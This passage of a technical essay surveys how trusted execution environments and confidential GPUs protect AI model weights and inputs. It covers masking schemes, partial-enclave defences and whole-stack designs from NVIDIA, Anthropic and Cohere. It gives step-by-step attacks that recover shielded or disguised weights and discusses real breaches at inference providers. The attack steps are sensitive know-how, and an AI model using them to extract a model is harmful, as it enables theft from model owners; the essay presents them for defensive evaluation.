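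For language models, a close equivalent is llama.cpp, an engine written in C and C++ that needs neither Python nor PyTorch. Erebor's tests used it to run a 7-billion-parameter model without a GPU. A model of that size would also fit in an SGX enclave on many current servers.

Memory bandwidth limits inference speed even when the engine is small. When a model serves one user, the processor has to read the weights again for every token. If the processor can read 200 GB a second, a 16 GB model can produce at most about 12 tokens a second. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, takes up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. It would fit in enclave memory only on the largest two-socket machines and would need about four seconds per token at the same reading speed. Storing the weights less precisely or serving several users in each pass would help, but GPUs benefit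 from both too.

### Slalom hides the input, not the weights

Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh introduced in 2018, keeps the enclave small and still uses a GPU. It sends the linear operations to an untrusted GPU and does the rest in the enclave. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, use the same kind of blinding, which hides the data from the GPU as follows:

1. The enclave rounds the input to whole numbers, adds a random mask and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. The result looks random to the GPU.
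2. The GPU multiplies the masked input by the weights and returns the product.
3. The enclave subtracts the product of the mask and the weights, which the enclave or the model's owner has calculated in advance.

Masking works because (x + r)W − rW = xW, where x is the input, r the mask and W the weights. Suppose one output is three times the first input plus five times the second. For inputs of 2 and 4, the correct output is 26. The enclave adds masks of 10 and 7, so the GPU receives 12 and 11 and returns 91. The masks alone would give 65, and subtracting that from 91 leaves 26.

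The GPU might also return a wrong answer, so the enclave checks it with Freivalds' algorithm. In advance, the enclave picks a secret random vector s and stores the product Ws. When the GPU returns y as the value of xW, the enclave tests whether y·s equals x·(Ws). As long as s stays hidden from the GPU, a wrong y will almost never pass. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 8,000 multiplications, while computing xW takes about 17 million.

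Slalom protects the hospital's scans without requiring trust in the GPU's driver, libraries or firmware. But it doesn't protect the model, because the GPU holds the weights unencrypted. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave Slalom out of their tests of defences against model theft.

Masking the weights in the same way would save the enclave no work. If the enclave gives the GPU W + R, where R is a fully random matrix, the GPU returns xW + xR and the enclave has to subtract xR. Zhou and colleagues point out that computing xR takes as much work as computing xW. The enclave can't compute xR in advance either, because it depends on the customer's input.

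Attention causes a similar problem even when the owner only wants to hide the input, because both sides of the multiplication come from the customer's text. If the enclave masks both, the result includes the product of each mask with the real data on the other side, and the enclave can't calculate those products before the request arrives.

### Keeping only some layers inside

Other systems try to protect the model by keeping part of it in the enclave, assuming that the exposed part is of little use to a thief. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption. They sorted ten such systems into five types and attacked one of each, configured as its designers recommended.

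The attack works because many owners start from a public model and adapt it with private data. The attacker takes a public model with the same or an equivalent structure and copies in every weight the defence leaves exposed. The attacker then sends the protected model some queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples, and trains the copy on the answers.

The main tests covered three image-recognition networks and four datasets. The table gives the stolen copy's accuracy for one of these twelve cases, the ResNet18 network on a set of small images in 100 categories. The last column compares the stolen copy's accuracy with what the attacker achieves when the whole model is in the enclave, averaged over all twelve cases.

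| Defence | What stays in the enclave | Accuracy of the copy | Average, compared with full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 times |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 times |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 times |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights and the non-linear layers | 74.8% | 3.91 times |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 79.3% | 3.76 times |
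| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers, with the other layers disguised | 78.5% | 4.28 times |
| Full protection | The whole model | 15.4% | 1.00 times |

All five defences left the attacker with a copy almost as good as the original. ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection, and Zhang and colleagues could recover 95% of the weights it had disguised.

Moving more of the model into the enclave helps, but to match full protection against theft, the four defences with adjustable settings had to run 82–95% of the computation there on average. The amount needed was also hard to predict. With AlexNet, protecting the deepest layers first required running 100% of the computation in the enclave for two datasets but only 39% for the other two.

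The attack would be harder against a model that its owner trained from scratch, because the attacker would have no similar public model to take the missing layers from. The attacker would still have the exposed layers, though, and the study doesn't show how much training it would take to replace the rest.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to dividing the model after training, because once a whole model has been trained on private data, any weight may contain private information. Their system, TEESlice, divides the model before training. It leaves a public model unchanged and trains small additions, called slices, on the private data. The slices and the non-linear layers run in the enclave, while the GPU runs the public part on masked data.

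With TEESlice, the enclave did about 5% of the computation on average, and stolen copies of the model were 1.23 times as accurate as copies stolen under full protection. TEESlice processed 41–86 images a second, compared with 2–8 when the whole model ran in the enclave and 103–495 on an unprotected GPU. Accuracy rose for AlexNet and fell by an average of 0.34% for the other models.

TEESlice suits a hospital that adapts a public model to its own scans. It can't help a company whose whole model is secret, because there is no public part to run on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining TEESlice with LoRA, which adapts a large language model by training a small number of added weights. But they tested TEESlice only on image models and BART, a fairly small language model.

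### Disguising the weights

Several later systems give the GPU every large matrix but disguise the weights first, using simple changes that the enclave can easily undo. TransLinkGuard shuffles the columns of a matrix, and TSQP multiplies them by secret factors. LoRO adds a low-rank mask, a pattern built from only a few vectors. ArrowCloak combines all three. NNSplitter instead changes a small fraction of the entries. According to *MirageNet* (2026), which proposes another defence of this kind, altering only some of the weights makes them easy to spot, because they stand out from the smooth curve that sorted weights normally form.

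Zhou and colleagues showed that all five systems share a weakness because they largely preserve the direction of each matrix column, treated as a vector. Shuffling reorders the columns and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Altering a few entries barely changes a column's direction, and a low-rank mask disturbs only a few of its many dimensions. Adapting a public model doesn't change the directions much either, so they still resemble those in the public model.

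Their attack works against a combination of all these disguises:

1. The attacker records several versions of the same matrix as the enclave changes its disguise. Tests of which columns depend on one another show how the columns in different versions match up.
2. The attacker compares four matched versions to find the few directions that the low-rank masks use, then removes the masks.
3. The attacker pairs each column with the one in the public model that points in the most similar direction. This reveals the original order and the approximate lengths.
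4. The attacker replaces entries that look altered with public values and trains the copy briefly, using at most 1% as much data as the original training.

Copies stolen from the five systems were 90.3–90.6% accurate on average, compared with 91.1% when the attacker had the real weights. An attacker with only the public model and the same data reached 62.5% accuracy. The largest model in these tests had 1.5 billion parameters.

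Zhou and colleagues then designed a stronger disguise that mixes the rows and columns of each matrix. It lowered the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, about what an attacker gets without access to the weights. But they tested it only against the original attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. Five earlier designs failed, so an owner should wait until others have tried to break this one before relying on it.

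The prototype was also slow. One block of BERT, a small language model, took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's arithmetic took about 5. Most of the rest was spent moving data and undoing the disguise. The enclave ran Python on Occlum, a library OS, so the trusted code was not small even though only a small part of the model ran inside.

### Reusing the masks

The attacks by both teams depend on a public model that resembles the secret one. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe an attack that needs no such model. Their main target is a system based on TransLinkGuard, which has to hide how it shuffled the weights. Before sending data to the GPU, the enclave adds a random mask and shuffles the data to match the weights. When the GPU returns the result, the enclave subtracts the mask's effect, as in Slalom.

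Calculating the effect of a fresh mask in the enclave took more than 70 milliseconds per layer for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It is much faster to prepare a small set of masks at start-up, such as ten, and combine them in new random proportions each time. The combinations look different, but they all lie in the same ten-dimensional space. An attacker who controls the machine can exploit this:

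1. The attacker sends the enclave an input of all zeros about a dozen times. Each output contains nothing but a mask, and together they reveal the space that contains every possible mask.
2. The attacker sends an input with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, then filters out the mask. The remainder shows where the enclave moved that position.
3. The attacker repeats this for all 14,336 positions, which reveals the whole shuffle and therefore the exact weights.

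In simulations of the protocol, the attack took about 6 minutes per layer for the 8-billion-parameter model and 101 minutes per layer for the 405-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a single-threaded program would need a little over three hours for the smaller model's 32 layers and about nine days for the larger model's 126. Preparing more masks delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

The same shortcut undermines how SOTER and TSQP check the GPU's work. They mix test inputs, whose answers are already known, into the real data and build these tests from a small fixed set. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' algorithm avoids this problem because its random vector never leaves the enclave.

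Using a fresh mask every time would stop the attack on the weights, but it makes the system too slow for conversation. With a 128-token prompt, the wait for the first token rose from 3.6 to 187 seconds. With eight requests at once, output fell from 18.6 to 0.5 tokens a second.

Preparing fresh masks in advance would only move the work earlier, and it would take a lot of storage. The masks and their effects would take up about 2.4 MB per token for just one matrix in each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model.

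### At the scale of current language models

Running a whole language model on a small engine is the safer of the two approaches because no weights leave the protected area. But it has published results only for models much smaller than the leading ones. TensorSCONE, secureTF and SeSeMI ran image models, and Erebor tested llama.cpp with a 7-billion-parameter model. An owner could use this approach today for a modest model with few users, or for work that can wait.

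Splitting the model has been done with larger models, but it has not kept their weights secure. Saini and colleagues' shielded 8-billion-parameter model produced about 18 tokens a second, compared with 240 on the unprotected GPU, and even that speed depended on reusing masks, which their attack defeats. They simulated the attack at 405 billion parameters but did not run a protected model of that size. TEESlice has a sounder design, but it has no results for large language models and protects only what the owner adds to a public model.

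None of these systems keeps a large proprietary model's weights secret while running the model fast enough for customers. To do both, the model's owner has to extend the protection to the GPU, which brings the GPU's driver and firmware back into the trusted code.

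## What whole-stack protection does for model weights

A confidential GPU exchanges only encrypted data with the processor, decrypts it in its own private memory and disables debugging features while it works. Together with a confidential VM, it can run a large model without revealing the weights to the host. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells access to its models on such hardware. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes the slowdown as modest, because the GPU's own arithmetic runs at full speed and the delay comes mainly from encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU. But the owner of the weights has to trust all the software in the VM, from the Linux kernel to the serving engine.

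Suppose an AI company licenses a large model to the hospital, which wants to run it on its own servers. NVIDIA's reference architecture for this situation is *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to it, the AI company keeps control of its weights and source code, while the hospital decides which data goes in and where the answers go.

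### From encrypted file to running model

The table follows the weights through the steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

| Step | What happens | What can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | The AI company builds and signs a VM image, encrypts the weights, and gives the key to a key service with rules for releasing it. | The AI company's own systems |
| Boot | The hospital's host starts the VM, and the hardware measures it. | Nothing on the server |
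| Attestation | A verifier sends a fresh random number. Software in the VM returns evidence about the processor, the GPU and the VM, tied to that number. | Nothing on the server |
| Key release | If the evidence matches the approved values, the key service sends the key into the VM over a secure channel. | Any software in the VM that can get the key |
| Decryption | The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory. | The VM's kernel, the inference server and the libraries it loads |
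| Transfer | The VM encrypts the weights again for the GPU, which decrypts them in its own memory. | The same software, plus the GPU's driver and firmware |
| Serving | The GPU uses the weights to answer requests that arrive over encrypted connections. | The same as during the transfer |

Deleting the VM's copy after the transfer would not change the last row, because the inference server can copy the weights back from the GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* therefore requires every component that can access the unencrypted weights to be inside the attested boundary.

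A different kind of GPU could make the trusted part much smaller. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which only the GPU can get the key to the weights. Software on the processor would only forward encrypted data, so a flaw there would not expose the weights. NVIDIA's GPUs depend more on the processor. Intel explains that a GPU's protection relies on the processor's protected environment to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data sent to it.

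The check before key release doesn't distinguish between programs in the VM either. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026) proposes a standard format for the combined evidence from an Intel VM and its GPU. The key service should release secrets only if the verifier trusts every component and has confirmed that they belong together. But the format doesn't describe how data may flow inside the workload, so it can't express a rule that only one small program may handle the weights.

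A weakness in the key service can undo the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a model owner who keeps the encrypted weights and the key in one cloud account. An attacker who takes over the administrator's login can change the rules for releasing the key and decrypt the weights without attacking the VM. The owner can avoid this by running a key service on a separate machine, but then has to write code that checks attestation correctly, which is hard. The owner can also generate the key inside the protected environment and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that effectively requires this for models that need protection from the most capable state attackers.

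### What the deployers say they trust

NVIDIA's architecture is a lift-and-shift design. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that companies can move any model into an enclave "without code changes". According to its *Reference Implementations*, the VM contains a minimal version of Ubuntu, the GPU driver and its libraries, an inference server and the attestation software. NVIDIA tested this on Dell servers with eight GPUs each, using a key service from Fortanix. NVIDIA leaves hardening the VM image to the model's owner.

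NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats the architecture doesn't cover, including vulnerable inference code in the VM, a malicious VM image from the model's owner, a compromised administrator of the key service, side channels and physical attacks. NVIDIA's guarantee to the AI company therefore assumes that the inference server has no exploitable flaws.

Anthropic is researching a design closer to partitioning, which it describes in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Most of the inference server runs outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often without affecting security. A small loader runs in a separate VM. It decrypts data, sends it to the GPU or other accelerator and returns encrypted results. The rest of the server uses the loader as if it were an accelerator that accepts only signed programs. A build server signs a program only after several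 engineers have reviewed it.

The trusted code in this design includes both the loader and the signed programs, so its size depends on how much arithmetic the signed programs cover. Anthropic gives no line count. It says that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established. For now, it relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. Anthropic presents the design as early research, not as a product.

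Cohere's service went live on 16 September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). It runs on Intel or AMD confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the TCB as deliberately small, but the TCB includes all the container images in the VM, and so the entire inference server. It also includes Intel's attestation service, the pipeline that builds the VM image, and the processor and GPU with their firmware, some of which is closed source.

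Cohere designed the service to protect prompts and responses, and its threat model doesn't include theft of the weights. The same hardware could help protect the weights, but only if releasing their key also depended on attestation. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes the keys for memory and customer traffic but not one for the weights.

Other companies also started by protecting customers' data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025, lists Apple, Google and Meta as running private inference systems. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing one.

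Products for protecting weights on a customer's machines are newer. In September 2026, OPAQUE released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding which servers may decrypt a model. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on confidential servers from AMD and Intel. But the public demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process with made-up evidence, and its 91 tests check the protocol's logic, not the hardware.

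### Four attackers

The benefit of a confidential server, and of a smaller TCB, depends on who is trying to steal the weights:

| Attacker | Does the hardware stop the theft? | Would a smaller TCB help? |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Usually | Somewhat |
| Remote user who sends crafted input | No, if the input exploits trusted code | Yes |
| Supplier of a compromised dependency | No | Yes |
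| Someone with physical access | Not reliably | No |

On an ordinary server, a host administrator can copy the weights from memory. NVIDIA's architecture is meant to prevent this, and also to stop the administrator from stealing unencrypted weights from the disk or using debugging tools on the VM. The TCB's size makes little difference to these attacks because the processor encrypts a large VM's memory in the same way as a small one's.

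The size of the TCB matters more when the host sends false input to the VM. The Heckler attack, for example, used an old feature of the Linux kernel that most cloud programs don't need. A large TCB also needs more security fixes, and each fix leaves behind an old version with a known flaw. If the key service still accepts that version, an administrator can start it, exploit the flaw and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The owner can prevent it by removing old versions from the approved list, but then any server that hasn't been updated can't get the key when it restarts.

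The protection also depends on which organization the administrator works for. NVIDIA offers another mode for AI labs that operate dedicated machines. With this mode, a lab doesn't have to trust the owner of the infrastructure, but it still has to trust its own host software and administrators, so the mode wouldn't stop a rogue employee at the lab.

In November 2026, a remote user attacked NEAR AI, which sells inference on confidential VMs. Its servers ran the inference engine SGLang, which has a route for updating a model's weights. Miller explains that this route can turn the data it receives into running code, so an administrator's password is supposed to protect it, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let the attacker's request reach the route from outside.

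The attacker could then run code on the server. In its incident report, NEAR AI (2026) says that on 8 November the attacker could have seen customers' requests, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. If the model had been secret, the attacker could probably have read its weights too, because SGLang has to load them.

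A smaller TCB could have changed the outcome. With a loader like Anthropic's, SGLang would run on the untrusted side, and an attacker who took it over would see only encrypted data. The attacker could still send requests to the loader, so the loader and its signed programs would have to withstand malicious requests, but the loader and programs wouldn't need a web server, a password system or a route for updating weights. Removing that route from SGLang would also have stopped this attack, but millions of lines of trusted code would have remained.

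Suppose an attacker adds malicious code to a Python package that the inference server uses. The AI company builds the package into its image and approves the new measurement. The hospital's server then passes attestation, receives the key and gives the malicious code access to the weights. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the malicious code runs inside the trusted environment.

Each additional package gives attackers another supplier to target, so having fewer dependencies reduces this risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries that the program requires and auditing those. The build tools also need protection, because a malicious compiler could compromise a small enclave as easily as a large one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that enclave developers were downloading build tools over an unencrypted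 connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

The essay on private AI clouds reports that in 2025, researchers with physical access broke NVIDIA's confidential computing, AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to the hardware. An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign false evidence for any software. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature can't show whether the attestation key is still inside the chip. The key service could therefore send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

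A small TCB doesn't prevent this because the attacker can forge the measurement of a tiny program as easily as that of a large one. Control over the building matters much more. If the AI company rents a guarded data centre, few people can reach the machines. But in NVIDIA's architecture the customer owns the servers, and the customer is one of the parties the AI company wants to keep from copying the weights. The AI company would have to rely on its contract with the hospital to rule out a physical attack. The RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite requires physical protection for models at its top two security levels.

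### What attestation of a large stack proves

Attestation shows which code a server loaded, but it doesn't show whether that code is sound. The more code there is, the harder that is to determine. NEAR AI's breach is an unusually clear example because outsiders had been reviewing its software for months.

The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had published a review of every NEAR AI image since July, dozens in all. According to Miller, teemoon noted in its August reviews that SGLang's control routes had no password. In September, it added that only NEAR AI's proxy protected those routes from outside access. But the reviewers missed both the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

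Public code and attestation had given the reviewers accurate information, and they came close to preventing the attack, but they didn't connect facts spread across two large programs. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, also missed a flaw in the encrypted service of Venice, a company that resells private inference. The flaw could have let Venice's own servers read the answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath these services. The reviewers might have found the flaws if the systems had been smaller, but more paid reviewers might also have found them.

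A match also proves little if the measurement leaves something out, as it did with the command-line arguments in Gramine's PyTorch example. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that settings and environment variables can also go unmeasured. The startup Tinfoil deals with this by including a configuration file in the measurement. A small program that runs first enforces the file's settings and checks the GPU's attestation.

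Even a complete measurement describes only the software at launch. An attacker who later takes over the kernel can replace programs or libraries without changing the launch measurement. In NEAR AI's case, malicious code ran on the server even though, as Miller puts it, the protected hardware "did its job".

#### Updates, reproducible builds and public logs

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the owner to register the new image's hash after every update, before the key service may release a production key. Cohere registers new values through its build pipeline, and customers' software checks servers against them automatically. This makes frequent updates practical, but customers then rely on the people and machines that approve each version, and few customers could review every release themselves.

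A reproducible build lets others check part of this process. Anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same program, so its hash should match the one in the attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage has to be reproducible, including the container and the final enclave image. Otherwise a compromised build machine could add instructions that reviewers of the source would never see.

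This has proved difficult for large systems. The essay on private AI clouds reports that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds in late 2025, and that Google had published no source code for its system. Security auditors rated the gap at Meta as high severity. Cohere says its build pipeline is reproducible and its container images are open source. At the September launch, however, Kerner described the release of the full serving stack as still planned.

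The AI company that owns the weights can check the image by reading its own source code and building the image on two separate machines. If the two builds differ, someone may have tampered with one of them. The hospital can check less if the image is secret. NVIDIA suggests that the parties can agree on signed files and measured builds without full access to each other's code, though it accepts that high-security deployments may still need a source review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a general-purpose loader whose code all parties can inspect, with only the model and the data kept secret.

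Public logs permanently record which versions a company approved or ran. They make it harder to give one customer a secretly altered version, and they let investigators check old evidence after a breach. But logs can't stop a flawed release, such as the same vulnerable inference server sent to thousands of customers, even if they record it correctly.

### Limits on what can leave the server

Some protections work even if the inference server is large and flawed. The simplest is to restrict its network access. In NVIDIA's tested configuration, the VM can make outgoing encrypted connections only to the attestation service, the key service and approved addresses for files and applications. Remote login is off. A malicious Python package in such a VM can read the weights but can't send them directly to an attacker's server.

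These rules are only as good as the list of approved addresses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that owners may approve too many addresses or forget to update the list when the software changes. An attacker may also be able to hide stolen data in the server's answers to customers.

A cap on outgoing data can also limit that route, because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Anthropic says it may add such a cap to servers that hold unencrypted weights. Gloria Z notes that the network could also impose a cap physically, since a cable can carry only so much data per second.

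A 25-gigabit network port, the slowest that NVIDIA lists for its test servers, could send out the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in under five minutes. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second for its users needs to send only 40 KB a second, at about four bytes of text per token. If its output were capped at that rate, stealing the weights would take about 234 days.

| What the attacker steals | Time at 40 KB a second |
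|---|---|
| 405-billion-parameter model, 810 GB | 234 days |
| The same model at a quarter of the precision | 59 days |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 16 GB | 4.6 days |
| A 32-byte decryption key | Less than a thousandth of a second |

The last row describes a serious problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that attackers may already control the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Such an attacker needs to steal only the key, and no practical cap would stop that. The VM should therefore erase the key as soon as it loads the model, and the owner should guard the encrypted copy as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load a model, and logging every use of it.

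The cap has to cover all the servers together, because an attacker who takes over 100 of them could copy a different part of the model from each and finish in a little over two days instead of 234. A cap also doesn't protect customers' prompts, which are short enough for an attacker to copy out unnoticed.

If software in the VM enforces the limit, an attacker who controls the kernel can turn it off. A separate device outside the VM protects better against remote users and malicious packages, but if the hospital owns that device, the limit doesn't protect the AI company from the hospital. Like the mediator in Ghosn and Kogias's design, the device has to be simple enough to trust.

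### Whether the protection is still meaningful

Supporters can cite a breach at a company that left the protection off. In 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which sells only private inference. Miller found that Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and concludes that proper use of the hardware should have stopped the attack. The attacker had come in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. A confidential VM is meant to keep such outside attackers away from the data, even if it contains millions of lines of code.

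Sceptics can point to NEAR AI, where the attacker got into the protected VM through the inference engine, and encrypted memory offered no protection from there. They can also cite NVIDIA's own exclusion of vulnerable inference code and physical attacks. Miller describes the incidents as part of a wave of AI-assisted exploits and research aimed at inference providers, so flaws in large serving engines are likely to be found faster than before.

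Both incidents concerned customers' prompts. A single leaked prompt can do harm, but a thief needs most of a model's weights to make a good copy. Limits on outgoing data can therefore offset much of the risk of a large TCB when the secret is a very large model, as long as the thief can't get the key. They protect a small model or a patient's scan much less, so the owner has to rely on the inference code itself.
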